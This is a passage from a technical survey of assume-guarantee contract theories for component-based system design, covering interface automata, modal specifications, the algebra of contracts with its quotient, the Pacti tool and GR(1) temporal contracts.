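Lamport's objection mainly concerns steps that people have to write. He accepted extra steps when a model checker did the work, and language models extend this exception to proofs that model checkers can't produce. If a language model can write a proof and a proof checker can verify it with little computation, a few hundred additional steps matter much less. But this ability also weakens one reason for dividing the proof, because the language model may be able to prove the whole system correct directly.

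A person or a program still has to find the assumptions. A proof checker can reject a false step, but it can't give a model the assumption that would make two proofs fit together. Contracts that didn't fit together were the most common failure in Xu and colleagues' tests on chained Dafny programs. Counterexamples help, as they do with L*, but a failed proof of an assumption doesn't always show whether the assumption is too strong or the component is faulty.

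Making proofs easier doesn't affect Lamport's second exception either. If the supplier won't disclose how the sensor works, a carmaker can't prove anything about the whole vehicle directly and has to rely on the sensor's contract.

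## Interface automata and modal specifications

A carmaker that buys parts with finished contracts first has to check whether the parts fit together. Many of the assumptions in these contracts concern the order of events, for example that a program opens a file before reading from it. In 2001 Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced interface automata, which express such assumptions in a form that a computer can check quickly.

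### Inputs that a component does not accept

An interface automaton is a set of states with transitions between them. Each transition is labelled with an input (written `?`), an output (`!`) or an internal action. Henzinger's 2004 lecture *Interface-based Design 3* gives the example of a file. At the start the file accepts only `open?`. Once open, it accepts `close?` and also `read?`, which it answers with `data!`. The starting state has no transition for `read?`, which expresses the assumption that nobody reads a closed file. The outputs express the guarantee that the file sends data only after a request. A single automaton therefore contains both the assumption and the guarantee of a contract, and both can change from state to state.

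Henzinger's main example is a sender that passes a client's messages to an unreliable network, trying each message twice before giving up. The version below also logs a failure before reporting it, as in a similar example in Larsen, Nyman and Wasowski's *Modal I/O Automata for Interface and Product Line Theories* (2007).

| Sender's state | Possible actions |
|---|---|
| idle | `msg?`, go to ready |
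| ready | `send!`, go to waiting |
| waiting | `ack?`, go to done; or `nack?`, go to retrying |
| retrying | `send!`, go to last try |
| last try | `ack?`, go to done; or `nack?`, go to logging |
| logging | `log!`, go to failed |
| failed | `fail!`, go to idle |
| done | `ok!`, go to idle |

The client outputs `msg!`, waits for `ok?` and starts again. The client also has an input `fail`, which neither of its states accepts. It therefore assumes that the sender never reports a failure.

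### Removing illegal states

To check whether the two automata are compatible, we first build their product. Each of its states is a pair of states, one from each automaton. When one component outputs an action that is an input of the other, both move at once, and the action becomes internal to the product. On any other action, one component moves alone. In this example the client is waiting for `ok?` whenever the sender isn't idle, so we can name each product state after the sender's state.

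A product state is illegal if one component can output a shared action that the other doesn't accept there. (Henzinger calls these error states.) The only illegal state here is "failed", where the sender can output `fail!` and the client accepts only `ok?`. A backward computation then finds every state from which the environment can't avoid an illegal one:

1. Remove all illegal states.
2. Remove any state from which an output or an internal step leads to a removed state. Repeat until there are no more.
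3. If the starting state is gone, the components are incompatible. Otherwise, the remaining states form the interface of the composition.

In the example, we remove "failed" and then "logging", because nothing outside can stop the sender from writing to its log. "Last try" stays because the only way from there to "logging" is the input `nack?`, and a network can avoid the problem by never sending it at that point. Six states remain, and in "last try" the composition now accepts only `ack?`. It therefore assumes that the network never rejects the same message twice. This assumption follows from the client's inability to handle a failure, although nobody wrote it down.

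Henzinger describes the computation as solving a game in which the environment tries to avoid the illegal states whatever the components do. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the product. It removes no more than necessary, so the resulting assumption is the weakest one that works.

Some pairs cannot work together in any environment. If a client opens the file twice in a row, the first `open` leads to an illegal state, where the client can send `open!` again but the file accepts only `read?` and `close?`. The environment cannot prevent the first `open` because it is internal to the pair, so the computation removes the starting state.

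*Synchronous and Bidirectional Component Interfaces* (Chakrabarti, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2002) shows how connecting two components can replace an assumption about some wires with an assumption about another. An adder assumes that its two control wires are never both 0. A counter drives these wires, counting down through 11, 10, 01 and 00 unless a reset signal sends it back to 11. Once the two are connected, nothing outside them can set the control wires directly, so an assumption about those wires would be useless. The backward computation replaces it with the assumption that the reset signal is on by the time the counter reaches 01.

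Illegal states can also represent overuse of a shared resource. In Henzinger's *Interface-based Design 4*, a printing component and a fax component each need the same device while they work. Neither ever receives an unexpected message, but a product state is still illegal if the components together use more than one device, so the composition refuses `fax?` during printing. A battery needs a different kind of limit, on the total energy used over a whole run. The environment must reach its goal before the energy runs out. Both kinds of game can be solved in polynomial time.

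The sender and the client rely on each other without causing the trouble that circular proof rules have to guard against. In an illegal state, one component is about to output an action that another doesn't accept, so the component about to output is the one that breaks the other's assumption. But the check covers only safety, so it also accepts two components that wait for each other forever.

### Some environment or every environment

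The sender and client count as compatible even though a bad enough network would make them fail. This is the optimistic view, in which two components are compatible if at least one environment lets them work together. In the pessimistic view, two components must work together in every environment, so the sender and client would be incompatible.

I/O automata, which Nancy Lynch and Mark Tuttle introduced in 1987, follow the pessimistic view. They look like interface automata, except that every state must accept every input, so illegal states can't occur. In the terms of de Alfaro and Henzinger's *Interface Theories for Component-Based Design*, an I/O automaton describes how a component behaves in an arbitrary environment, while an interface automaton describes what it expects from its environment. The case for I/O automata is that a component, like Abadi and Lamport's keyboard, can't control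 its inputs, so a complete description should cover all of them. Anything one proves about such a component then holds in any environment.

Chakrabarti and colleagues object that designers then have to specify responses to inputs that they know will never occur. The client's designer, for example, would have to decide what the client does if `fail` arrives before it has sent anything. Some hardware doesn't fit this approach. On a bidirectional bus, several components take turns writing to the same wires, and no component could work in an environment that writes at the same time as it does. Chakrabarti and colleagues modelled the PCI bus, which connects devices inside a computer, by assuming that at most one component writes at any time.

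De Alfaro and Henzinger (2005), in *Interface-based design*, give another reason for optimism: it lets designers check part of a system before they know the rest. A team can connect the sender to the client before choosing a network, and learn from the result what kind of network to look for. A pessimistic check would reject the pair at that stage. But an optimistic "yes" depends on an assumption about the network that someone still has to discharge. If the sender and client will be sold as a finished product for use on any network, the pessimistic answer is the relevant one.

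### Alternating refinement

Suppose a supplier wants to replace the sender with a new version. In many older theories, the new version refines the old one if the old one could already do everything the new one can. This works for outputs but not for inputs. A sender that never accepts `nack?` meets this definition, but it would fail on a network that rejects a message once.

Interface automata use alternating refinement, which treats inputs and outputs in opposite ways. A component F refines a component G if, starting from their initial states:

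- F accepts every input that G accepts.
- G can produce every output that F produces.
- After each of these actions, the two conditions hold again for the states that F and G have reached.

In Henzinger's example, a new sender also accepts a command `once?`, which makes it try to send a message only once. The new sender refines the old one because it handles all the old inputs as before. Liskov and Wing's rule similarly allows a procedure to be replaced by one with weaker preconditions and stronger postconditions. Here the rule applies at every step of a message exchange.

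If two interfaces are compatible, separate suppliers can each refine one of them without seeing the other's work. The two refinements will still be compatible, and their composition will refine the composition of the original interfaces. De Alfaro and Henzinger call this independent implementability. A computer can check alternating refinement in quadratic time by starting with all pairs of states and striking out those that violate a condition. Checking that program code matches its interface is undecidable in general, though tools such as the model checker BLAST could do it for some C programs of more than 100,000 lines.

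Alternating refinement lets a component produce fewer outputs, or none at all. A sender that accepts every message and never sends anything refines the sender in the table, so a supplier could deliver it and meet the contract. Lüttgen and Vogler (2013), in *Modal Interface Automata*, call this kind of component a black hole and point out that it refines every interface automaton with the same inputs and outputs.

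### Transitions that must or may be present

Kim Larsen and Bent Thomsen had already published a remedy in 1988, a theory of modal specifications, which have two kinds of transition. An implementation has to include every "must" transition, but it can omit those that are only "may" transitions. Every must transition is also a may transition, because a specification allows whatever it requires. If a state has no transition for an action, that action is forbidden there.

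*Weighted Modal Transition Systems* (2012) gives the example of an email system that receives an email, may scan it for viruses or decrypt it, and must then deliver it. A specification with only one kind of transition could not express this. If every transition were optional, a system that lost every email would satisfy the specification, and if every transition were required, a system without a virus scanner would violate it.

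One modal specification refines another if it keeps all the must transitions and adds no new may transitions. A designer can make an optional transition compulsory or delete it, and has an implementation once no optional transitions are left. The designer can choose differently each time the option arises, so an implementation could scan the first email and not the second. Some versions also let a designer replace an action with a more specific one. *Behavioural Conformances based on Lax Couplings* (2025) derives this kind of refinement from a general theory for comparing behaviours.

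Larsen and colleagues found that interface automata are a special case of modal specifications in which inputs are required and outputs are optional. Alternating refinement and modal refinement coincide if unaccepted inputs are modeled as leading to a state where anything is allowed. They concluded that the real strength of interface automata is that they record who controls each action. Without that record, the backward computation couldn't distinguish `log!`, which the environment can't prevent, from `nack?`, which it can.

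Their modal I/O automata record both, so a designer can require `send!` and rule out the black hole. A product state is now illegal if one component may output something that the other isn't required to accept.

The same paper defines a more lenient composition for product lines, where a manufacturer chooses one version of each part from a catalogue. Only one choice of versions has to work, so the backward computation follows only must transitions. If `fail!` is required and `log!` is optional, the computation removes "failed" but keeps "logging", because the manufacturer could choose a sender that never takes the `log!` step from "logging" to "failed".

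### An error and its repair

Larsen and colleagues stated a theorem that their modal I/O automata allow independent implementability. The theorem was false. *Modal interfaces*, a 2009 paper, reported that their composition was incorrect, and Lüttgen and Vogler later published a very small counterexample. With invented names for the actions, it goes as follows:

- Component Q accepts `start?` and may then output `alarm!`.
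- Component P has `alarm` as an input but never accepts it.
- Component Q′ accepts `start?` and then does nothing. It refines Q, because the alarm was optional.

When we compose P with Q, the state after `start` is illegal, so we remove it and the composition no longer accepts `start?`. The composition of P with Q′ has no illegal states, so it still accepts `start?`. A modal specification forbids any action for which it has no transition, so the composition of P with Q forbids `start?`. The composition of P with Q′ therefore doesn't refine it, even though Q′ is a valid replacement for Q.

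A missing input means different things in the two theories. In an interface automaton, it means that the environment must not send the input, and a refinement may accept it. In a modal specification, it means that the component must not accept the input. The backward computation removes inputs that the environment must not send, but under modal refinement their absence meant that the component must not accept them.

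Raclet, Badouel and colleagues corrected this in *A Modal Interface Theory for Component-based Design* (2011), which unifies interface automata and modal specifications. When they remove a state, they redirect the transitions that led to it to a new state in which everything is allowed and nothing is required. The composition of P and Q then allows `start?` followed by any behaviour, so the composition of P and Q′ refines it. Their theory covers only deterministic interfaces, where a state and an action determine the next state. Composing three interfaces could also give different results depending on which two are composed first.

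Lüttgen and Vogler used a different repair that also works for nondeterministic interfaces. They require every input that appears in an interface and always let refinements accept additional ones. Outputs can still be required or optional, so the black hole remains excluded. Inputs, however, can no longer be optional. For example, a designer can't specify that a component may ignore a reset command but must restart within two steps if it accepts one.

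Optional inputs cause no such difficulty on the pessimistic view. Sebastian Bauer and colleagues developed a pessimistic modal theory in 2010, in which two components can be composed only if their product can't reach an illegal state at all. Nothing has to be removed from the product, so a missing input has only one meaning. Lüttgen and Vogler (2013), in *Richer Interface Automata with Optimistic and Pessimistic Compatibility*, acknowledge this advantage, but they find the pessimistic view less intuitive and note that it allows far fewer compositions. *Interface Theories for (A)synchronously Communicating Modal I/O-Transition Systems* (2011) relaxes the condition slightly by letting the receiver of a message first complete any internal steps it must take. Later optimistic theories brought optional inputs back by adding a special state, which an implementation can refine in any way, for inputs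 that the environment shouldn't send.

### Several requirements on one component

Must transitions also make it possible to detect contradictory requirements. Two interface automata with the same inputs and outputs never contradict each other, because the black hole refines both. Two modal interfaces can. To combine them, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, require whatever either interface requires and allow only what both allow:

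```
must(q1, q2) = must(q1) ∪ must(q2)
may(q1, q2)  = may(q1) ∩ may(q2)
```

A combined state is inconsistent if it requires an action that it doesn't allow. Another backward computation removes these states and the optional transitions that lead to them. If a required transition leads to a removed state, the state it starts from is inconsistent too.

In their parking garage example, each requirement is a small modal interface. One requirement is that the entry gate must be able to open after the machine issues a ticket. Suppose another forbids the gate to open while the garage is full. There is then an inconsistent state, in which the garage is full and a driver holds a new ticket. If issuing tickets is optional, the computation deletes that step, so the combined interface forbids the machine to issue tickets when the garage is full. If a third requirement makes the machine issue a ticket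 on every request, the inconsistency spreads back to the state in which a driver requests one. If it reaches the starting state, no component can meet all three requirements. *Mixed Nondeterministic-Probabilistic Interfaces* (2020) uses the same kind of pruning for interfaces that also contain probabilities.

In this procedure, the computer removes states that no implementation could satisfy, whereas in composition it removes states that the environment must avoid. Both procedures have counterparts in the general theory of Benveniste and colleagues, which covers both interfaces and assumption-guarantee pairs. *The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020) shows that interface automata also fit an algebraic account of the quotient, the weakest contract for a missing component.

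## The algebra of contracts

An interface automaton puts the assumption and the guarantee into one machine. Incer Romeo reports in *The Algebra of Contracts* (2022) that engineers in industry find it more natural to write them separately. Calculating with such pairs requires rules for combining the assumptions and guarantees of two contracts.

Many of these rules come from SPEEDS, a European project on embedded systems such as those in cars and aircraft. A carmaker has to combine the contracts of parts from different suppliers. It also has to combine several contracts for the same part, because separate teams may specify what the part computes, its timing, and what happens when something fails. These concerns are called viewpoints. In 2007, Benveniste and colleagues published a theory intended to let all the teams work at the same time and still combine their results.

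### Contracts as pairs of sets

In this theory, components, environments, assumptions and guarantees are all sets of behaviours. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A contains the behaviours that satisfy the assumption and G those that satisfy the guarantee. A component M meets, or implements, the contract if M ∩ A ⊆ G. An environment is valid if all its behaviours lie in A.

The condition on M is equivalent to M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A contains all behaviours outside A. The set G ∪ ¬A is therefore the largest implementation and contains all the others. Replacing G with G ∪ ¬A does not change the contract's implementations or environments. A contract in this form is called saturated.

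Saturation matters when we compare contracts. Suppose a supplier offers a sensor that assumes nothing and guarantees that the error is within 1 m whenever the speed is within 20 m/s. This sensor can obviously replace the one in the running example, which assumes a speed within 20 m/s and guarantees an error within 1 m. But its guarantee looks weaker, because it allows an error of 5 m at 25 m/s. Once we saturate the original contract, its guarantee allows that too, and the two guarantees are the same set. For saturated contracts, refinement is then a matter of two inclusions:

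(A, G) refines (A′, G′) if A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′.

The saturated form is meant for calculation and is awkward to read. Incer Romeo gives the example of an amplifier whose output equals its input as long as the input stays below 2 volts. In saturated form, the contract guarantees that either the output equals the input or the input is at least 2 volts. The extra clause adds no information beyond the assumption. All contracts below are saturated unless otherwise noted.

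### Composition

Suppose we connect an implementation of (A1, G1) to an implementation of (A2, G2). The contract (A, G) for the pair should meet three conditions:

1. Any two implementations, once connected, implement (A, G).
2. Any environment that satisfies A, together with any implementation of the second contract, satisfies A1.
3. Any environment that satisfies A, together with any implementation of the first contract, satisfies A2.

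Many contracts meet these conditions, and we want the most refined one, which has the largest A and the smallest G. The largest implementations are G1 and G2 themselves, so conditions 2 and 3 become A ∩ G2 ⊆ A1 and A ∩ G1 ⊆ A2. We can rewrite them as A ⊆ A1 ∪ ¬G2 and A ⊆ A2 ∪ ¬G1. The largest set that satisfies both is

A = (A1 ∪ ¬G2) ∩ (A2 ∪ ¬G1).

In a saturated contract, any behaviour that violates the guarantee satisfies the assumption, so ¬G1 ⊆ A1 and ¬G2 ⊆ A2. This simplifies the formula, and condition 1 gives the guarantee:

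```
A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)
G = G1 ∩ G2
```

The assumption A adds the set ¬(G1 ∩ G2) to A1 ∩ A2 because each component is part of the other's environment and may already ensure some of what the other assumes. With A1 ∩ A2 alone, the outside world would have to satisfy both assumptions in full. The added set contains the behaviours in which at least one component breaks its guarantee. These can't occur if both components meet their contracts, so the outside world doesn't have to prevent them.

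For example, let the first component be the sensor and the second the weak motor from the first section, which assumes nothing and guarantees a speed of at most 18 m/s. A1 ∩ A2 contains all behaviours with speeds up to 20 m/s, and ¬(G1 ∩ G2) contains all behaviours with speeds over 18 m/s. Their union contains every behaviour, so the sensor's assumption is discharged and the composed contract assumes nothing. It guarantees a speed of at most 18 m/s and an error of at most 1 m.

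A contract for a finished product shouldn't mention the product's internal variables. To remove an internal variable p, Benveniste and colleagues replace the assumption A with "A holds for every value of p" and the guarantee G with "G holds for some value of p". The environment can't control p, so it has to satisfy the assumption whatever p is. A user who can't see p knows only that some value of p satisfies the guarantee.

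### Several contracts for one part

The SPEEDS example of viewpoints is a system with a control unit and a monitoring unit, which has inputs a and b and one output. Two contracts describe the whole system:

- Normal operation: if the control unit works, the output is on exactly when a and b are both on.
- Fault handling: if the monitoring unit works, the output is never on while a is off.

The system has to meet both contracts. Their conjunction, (A1 ∪ A2, G1 ∩ G2), is the least demanding contract that refines both. Its assumption is that at least one unit works. If only the monitoring unit works, the system still has to keep the output off while a is off.

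Incer Romeo's thesis adds another way to combine viewpoints, called merging, which assumes A1 ∩ A2 and guarantees both promises only under that joint assumption. It therefore requires less of the part than conjunction does, and more of the environment. Here it would assume that both units work, so it would no longer require anything of the system after a fault. Merging suits a datasheet that lists all the operating conditions a buyer must respect and guarantees nothing outside them.

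Conjunction also lets teams analyze their viewpoints separately. Suppose two components each have a functional contract and a timing contract. One team can compose the two functional contracts while another composes the two timing contracts. The conjunction of their results holds for the whole system, though it may be weaker than what they could prove by considering function and timing together. If the viewpoints of different components interact through internal variables, it is less clear when to use conjunction and when to use composition. For such cases, Benveniste and colleagues defined fusion, which composes every subset of the contracts, removes the internal variables and takes the conjunction of the results.

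### The quotient

A carmaker often has a contract (A, G) for the whole system and a component with contract (A1, G1) that it wants to reuse. It then needs a contract for whatever is missing. The quotient is the least demanding contract that does the job. According to Incer Romeo, the standard monograph on contracts still stated in 2018 that nobody knew a quotient for contracts of this kind. The thesis gives the formula:

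```
assumption:  A ∩ G1
guarantee:   (G ∩ A1) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G1)
```

The missing component may assume whatever the whole system assumes, and also that the existing component meets its guarantee. It must provide the system's guarantee and satisfy the existing component's assumption.

The quotient's defining property is that a contract (A′, G′), composed with (A1, G1), refines (A, G) exactly when (A′, G′) refines the quotient. To prove it, we write out what it means for the composition to refine (A, G):

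1. A ⊆ (A′ ∩ A1) ∪ ¬(G′ ∩ G1)
2. G′ ∩ G1 ⊆ G

Line 1 is equivalent to A ∩ G1 ∩ G′ ⊆ A′ ∩ A1, which we can split into a condition on A′ and a condition on A1:

- A ∩ G1 ∩ G′ ⊆ A′. Since (A′, G′) is saturated, A′ already contains everything outside G′, so this is equivalent to A ∩ G1 ⊆ A′.
- A ∩ G1 ∩ G′ ⊆ A1. This is equivalent to G′ ⊆ A1 ∪ ¬(A ∩ G1).

Line 2 is equivalent to G′ ⊆ G ∪ ¬G1. Since (A, G) is saturated, G contains ¬A, so we can write this as G′ ⊆ G ∪ ¬(A ∩ G1). Combining the two upper bounds on G′ gives G′ ⊆ (G ∩ A1) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G1). Together with A ∩ G1 ⊆ A′, this is the condition for (A′, G′) to refine the quotient. Every step works in both directions, which completes the proof.

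Swapping the assumption and guarantee in the existing component's contract gives (G1, A1), the contract from its environment's side, where the environment relies on G1 and provides A1. The quotient is the merging of (A, G) with this swapped contract, which makes the formula easier to remember.

The main operations are:

| Operation | Assumption | Guarantee | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2) | G1 ∩ G2 | connected components |
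| Conjunction | A1 ∪ A2 | G1 ∩ G2 | viewpoints that must each hold separately |
| Merging | A1 ∩ A2 | (G1 ∩ G2) ∪ ¬(A1 ∩ A2) | viewpoints under joint conditions |
| Disjunction | A1 ∩ A2 | G1 ∪ G2 | a family of similar products |
| Quotient | A ∩ G1 | (G ∩ A1) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G1) | a missing component |

### The sensor and the controller again

Both bounds in the running example's two circular contracts refer to the same instant, so we can work out what the contracts imply by looking at one instant. In saturated form, the sensor guarantees that the error is within 1 m or the speed is over 20 m/s, and the controller guarantees that the speed is within 20 m/s or the error is over 1 m.

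| Speed bound | Error bound | Both guarantees kept? | In the composed assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | yes | yes |
| holds | fails | no, the sensor breaks its own | yes |
| fails | holds | no, the controller breaks its own | yes |
| fails | fails | yes | no |

The composed guarantee is that both bounds hold or both fail, and the composed assumption is that they don't both fail. If the environment satisfies this assumption, both bounds hold. But speed and error are internal variables of the vehicle. When we remove them, the assumption must hold for every speed and every error, including 30 m/s with an error of 1.5 m, so no behaviour, and therefore no real environment, can satisfy it. The guarantee becomes trivially true, so it no longer constrains the vehicle.

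This is the right answer, because the contracts do allow both bounds to fail. The algebra is sound, so we can't use it to derive from these two contracts that the vehicle is safe. It also doesn't remove the circularity, so the one-step delay that made the reasoning valid earlier has to be in the contracts before we compose them.

The delay also helps only if the condition on speed is part of the sensor's guarantee. Suppose the sensor's contract assumes nothing and guarantees the whole delayed statement from the earlier proof, including that condition. With a matching contract for the controller, the composed guarantee contains exactly the behaviours in which both bounds always hold. If "the speed is always within 20 m/s" is instead the sensor's assumption, saturation adds to its guarantee every behaviour in which the vehicle ever exceeds that speed. These include behaviours in which both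 bounds fail from the start, so the delay no longer helps.

The quotient shows what would be enough without a delay. Suppose the carmaker wants the error to stay within 1 m, with no assumption, and has already bought the sensor. The formula then gives the missing controller a contract that guarantees a speed within 20 m/s. The controller in the example doesn't meet this contract because it may exceed that limit when the reports are wrong, so the carmaker would need one that keeps to the limit even then.

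### No notion of cause

In the algebra, a component is any set of behaviours, whether or not anyone could build it. The empty set implements every contract because it has no behaviour that could violate a guarantee. The impossible controller described earlier, which speeds because the sensor will fail later, also implements its own contract, since a set of complete histories doesn't record which event caused which.

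A contract is realizable if some component can meet it by reacting only to what it has already observed. Contracts that are each realizable can be unrealizable when combined, as the parking garage requirements could be. In the 2007 report's example, one contract rules out some responses to an input and another rules out the rest.

Benveniste and colleagues partly fixed this in 2007 by recording whether the component or its environment controls each variable. An implementation then has to accept every history of the variables it doesn't control, which excludes the empty set. They call two contracts compatible only if the composed assumption allows every history of the variables that the components control. The sensor and controller contracts are incompatible because their composed assumption forbids some histories of speed and error, which the components control, so no environment can enforce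 it.

The test still applies to complete histories. A component that at each step outputs its next input accepts every input history, so it passes, though nobody can build it. Excluding such components requires a model in which a component chooses each output before the next input arrives, as in the games behind interface automata. A contract computed with the formulas above therefore needs a separate check that it is realizable.

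### The meta-theory and a computer-checked proof

By the 2010s, many contract theories had similar operations. In 2018, Benveniste and colleagues set out a meta-theory intended to cover them all. It does not define components and requires only an operation that connects some pairs of them. A contract consists of two sets of components, the environments and the implementations it permits. One contract refines another if it permits at least the same environments and no additional implementations. The conjunction of two contracts is the least demanding contract that refines both, and their composition is the most refined contract that meets the three conditions listed earlier.

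Interface automata, modal interfaces, rely-guarantee reasoning and pairs of behaviour sets all fit these definitions, so anything proved in the meta-theory is true for each of them. But the meta-theory doesn't include any methods of computation, so each theory has to supply its own formula for "the most refined contract that meets these conditions".

Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, used the proof assistant Coq to prove that the formulas for refinement, conjunction and composition on pairs of sets match the meta-theory. They did not prove this for the quotient. They believed theirs was the first computer-checked theory of such contracts for system design.

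Most of the difficulty in Coq came from the fact that components usually have different variables. The written theory assumes that the missing variables have already been added, but Kastenbaum and colleagues had to define how to extend a set of behaviours to more variables and how to remove variables. Their first attempt stored the values in a list of fixed length, which made it impossible to compose contracts with different variables. They have only partly verified composition for components with different variables. They also warn that composing contracts doesn't guarantee that any component can implement the result or that any environment satisfies it.

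### Hypercontracts

Some requirements are about a component's behaviours taken together. An average response time over all possible runs, which Abadi and Lamport excluded from their specifications, is one example. Secrecy is another. Incer Romeo considers a device with a secret bit, a public bit and an output that should depend only on the public one. We might try to write this as "the output equals the public bit". But suppose the device has just these two behaviours:

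| Public bit | Secret bit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output equals the public bit in both behaviours, yet anyone who sees the output also learns the secret. A device that allowed all four combinations of public and secret bits, with the same output rule, would reveal nothing about the secret. The leak comes from the missing behaviours, so no test of one behaviour at a time can detect it.

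Such a requirement is called a hyperproperty. It is a set of acceptable components, whereas an ordinary property is a set of acceptable behaviours. Hypercontracts, which Incer Romeo developed with several colleagues, are contracts whose assumptions and guarantees can be hyperproperties. They also have composition and quotient operations. In one example, the quotient specifies what to add to a partly built device so that unprivileged users can't learn the secret.

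With ordinary contracts, removing behaviours from an implementation always leaves an implementation. This can fail with the more general contracts. For example, the leaking device is the safe device with two behaviours removed, but it violates secrecy.

### Pacti and the elimination of variables

The formulas give correct results that are often hard to use. Suppose two amplifiers are connected in series. The first assumes that its input x is below 2 volts in magnitude and guarantees y = x. The second assumes that y is below 1 volt and guarantees z = y. An engineer would say that the pair guarantees z = x if x is below 1 volt. The composition formula instead gives an assumption that still includes the internal voltage y and has three alternatives, two of which describe an amplifier breaking its guarantee.

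Pacti is an open-source tool that computes the contract an engineer would want. It does this by solving two kinds of elimination problem, an approach described in Incer Romeo's thesis. In both, φ is the condition to simplify, Γ is what we already know from the rest of the contracts, and y is the variable to remove.

- Strengthening: find a condition without y that, together with Γ, implies φ. The weakest one is "for every y, Γ implies φ".
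- Weakening: find a condition without y that follows from Γ and φ. The strongest one is "for some y, Γ and φ both hold".

Pacti composes contracts by strengthening assumptions and weakening guarantees. For the amplifiers, since y = x, the assumption that y is below 1 volt becomes the assumption that x is below 1 volt. The guarantees y = x and z = y become z = x. The result may be less precise than the exact composition, but its guarantees hold whenever its assumptions do. For a quotient, Pacti instead weakens assumptions and strengthens guarantees, so the computed contract may be stricter than necessary, but any component that satisfies it is a valid choice for the missing component.

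One component's guarantee can be used to simplify the other's assumption, but Incer Romeo shows that this can't safely be done in both directions at once. In the running example, doing so would remove both assumptions and appear to prove both bounds, which is the unsound circular rule again. Pacti does not allow two contracts to be composed in a loop if an output of one feeds an input that the other's assumption restricts, so it would reject the composition of the sensor and the controller.

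### Contracts about events over time

Pacti originally handled only conditions in propositional logic and linear arithmetic, which can't express "always" or "again and again". Other tools could check contracts with temporal conditions, but couldn't compute the contract of a connected system or a missing component. In October 2026 Yiğit Narter, Emily Zhao and Inigo Incer (the Incer Romeo of the thesis) extended Pacti to compute both for contracts written in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic, in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. Each assumption or guarantee can include conditions on the start, conditions on every step, and conditions that must become true again and again. A condition may also refer to a fixed number of later steps.

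Their main example is an emergency-braking system that works in steps of one second:

- A supervisor measures the distance to an obstacle, up to 30 m. It treats 10 m or less as urgent, 10 to 15 m as a warning, and anything further as clear. It chooses whether to move, slow down or stop, and sends a speed command.
- The vehicle follows the command to within 0.5 m/s. It assumes that commands fit the chosen mode, so a command to move must be at least 2 m/s.
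- A third component predicts the remaining clearance.

When Pacti composed the supervisor and vehicle contracts, the result included an assumption that was in neither contract: if the situation is clear, the obstacle is at least 20 m away. In clear mode, the supervisor's command can be as low as a tenth of the distance, so at 17 m it may send 1.7 m/s, which the vehicle doesn't accept as a command to move.

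The supervisor treats everything beyond 15 m as clear, so the composed contract in effect assumes that no measurement ever falls between 15 and 20 m. But an approaching obstacle will probably be measured in that range. The computed assumption shows where the mismatch is, and a designer would do better to fix it by changing the supervisor's smallest command.

They also computed a quotient for the supervisor. The target required the vehicle's speed in the next second to leave at least 1 m of clearance, and to reach 1.5 m/s again and again when the situation is clear. The quotient requires the commanded speed in m/s to be at most the distance in metres minus 1.5, and to be at least 2 m/s again and again when the situation is clear. Both limits allow for the vehicle's tracking error of 0.5 m/s. They used Pacti to confirm that the existing supervisor meets this contract under the target's assumptions.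 The compositions and the quotient together took 0.93 seconds.

### What the temporal version gives up

Exact elimination is sometimes impossible within GR(1). Suppose we want a condition on s alone that guarantees, for every possible p, that if p is true infinitely often, then p and s are true together infinitely often. If s is false infinitely often, we can choose a p that is true exactly when s is false, and the guarantee fails. So s must eventually become true and stay true, which GR(1) cannot express.

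The new method therefore only computes sound approximations. It treats each condition separately, over a short window of steps. It gives each variable a separate copy for every step in the window, so that a standard solver can handle the problem, but it loses anything that depends on earlier steps. For example, suppose p is true at the start and the next value of p always equals the current q, and we want p always to equal s. The exact requirement is that s is true at the start and the next value of s always equals the current q. The method finds no usable condition, because it doesn't consider the earlier step that determined p.

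Narter, Zhao and Incer compared the method with exact answers on 8,000 small random problems of each kind. It never gave an unsound result. On problems with nontrivial answers, strengthening was exact in 35% of cases and weakening in 79%. Many of the inexact strengthenings came from random conditions that contradict themselves on some histories. Without those conditions, strengthening was exact in 90% of cases. These percentages mainly show where the method loses precision, because random formulas aren't engineering specifications. An inexact composition could make a tool reject a suitable environment, and an inexact quotient could rule out a suitable part.

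Running time depends mostly on how many variables the method has to remove. In one family of problems with true-or-false variables, strengthening took 0.06 seconds for two variables and 27 seconds for six, and it exceeded the 600-second limit for eight. With real-valued variables and linear conditions, it took less than 0.8 seconds even for eight. Longer systems were manageable if each connection added only one variable. A chain of eight components, each able to shift a signal by up to 0.5, took 2.8 seconds to compose. Every component assumed a signal between 0 and 100, and Pacti correctly narrowed the range for the first input to between 3.5 and 96.5.

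There is also an exact method, which translates the conditions into automata. The three researchers ran it with the tool Spot on problems designed to be hard for it:

| Problem | New method | Exact method |
|---|---|---|
| 4 "again and again" conditions to simplify | 0.19 s | 1.1 s |
| 5 such conditions | 0.23 s | 62 s |
| 6 such conditions | 0.28 s | over 300 s |
| 1 such condition, 7 variables to remove | 137 s | 7.8 s |

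The exact method is better when there are many variables to remove and few recurring conditions. But it produces an automaton, which Pacti can't use as a contract in the next design step without a further translation.

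## Contract tools in aerospace and automotive engineering

Contract algebra helps an aircraft maker or carmaker only if its engineers can write contracts for a real design and a tool can check them. Since about 2006, when the SPEEDS project began, researchers have built tools that attach contracts to architecture models. An architecture model lists a system's components, their inputs and outputs, and the connections between them, often before anyone has written the software.

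Two of these tools are AGREE and OCRA. The avionics company Rockwell Collins (now Collins Aerospace) and the University of Minnesota developed AGREE. OCRA comes from Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Italy.

### From an architecture model to a counterexample

Cimatti and Tonetta (2014), in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, demonstrate OCRA on the brakes of an aircraft wheel. They write a contract for the whole system, split the system into a control unit and hydraulics, and write contracts for both:

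| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | the two pedal signals agree; at most one fault | the brakes respond to the pedal within 10 time units |
| Control unit, response | the two pedal signals agree; at most one fault | while the unit is valid, its command responds within 5 |
| Control unit, validity | at most one fault | the unit is always valid |
| Hydraulics | none | the brakes respond to the command within 5 |

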